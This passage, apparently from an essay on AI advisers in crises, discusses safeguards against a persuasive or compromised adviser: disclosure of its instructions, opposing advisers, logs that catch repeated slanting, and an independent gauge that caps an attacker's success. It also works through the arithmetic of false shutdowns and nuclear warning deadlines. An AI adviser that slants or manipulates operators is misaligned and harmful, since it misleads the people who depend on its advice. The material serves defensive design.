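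A promise that covered the advice would have to be more detailed. Governments could agree that no warning of an attack will rest on an AI assessment alone, that officers will tell the leader which parts of a briefing a model wrote, and that every list of options will include waiting. Other countries would find these commitments hard to verify, which may be one reason governments have preferred the simpler promise. But a government could adopt the same rules for its own protection without an agreement.

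### When the decision is due in minutes

An operator with two minutes to act on an alarm can't read a debate or check sources, so the safeguards that still help are mostly those the organisation set up beforehand.

| Safeguard | Decision due in weeks | Decision due in two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the adviser's instructions | Halved persuasion in one trial | Helps only if the operator already knows them |
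| A first judgement before the advice | Gives colleagues something to compare | Uses up scarce time |
| An opposing adviser | Helps if it has its own evidence | Little time to weigh two cases |
| Fact-checking | Finds false claims, and omissions if staff have the records | No time |
| Logs | Good at catching repeated slanting | Useful only afterwards |
| A second approver with separate information | Strong | Works if that person is already in the room |
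| Independent instruments and automatic limits | Strong | Strong |

Designers could also restrict how an AI system communicates when it advises operators in emergencies. Leading models lost their advantage over champion debaters when researchers limited them to human speed and response length, so a control-room system might show one short recommendation and the two readings behind it. This would make the advice quicker to check, but it wouldn't stop an operator from following a false recommendation out of habit.

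An independent instrument can. Suppose a plant allows a valve to open only if the AI adviser and a separate pressure gauge both indicate that it is safe, and otherwise shuts down automatically. If the gauge is wrong 2% of the time, an attacker who controls the adviser succeeds in only about 2% of attempts, however persuasive the adviser is. The price is some unnecessary shutdowns. If an untampered adviser is wrong 1% of the time and its errors are independent of the gauge's, the two will disagree in about 3% of cases:

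0.01 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.99 ≈ 0.03

Many plant operators could accept that, because a shutdown is expensive but safe. The arrangement protects the plant only if the attacker can't also reach the gauge, so the two should not share a network.

A leader who receives warning of a nuclear attack has no safe default, because striking back at a false alarm and failing to respond to a real attack could both be disastrous. The best protection may be to remove the deadline for deciding. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait to retaliate until it knows whether the warning was true.
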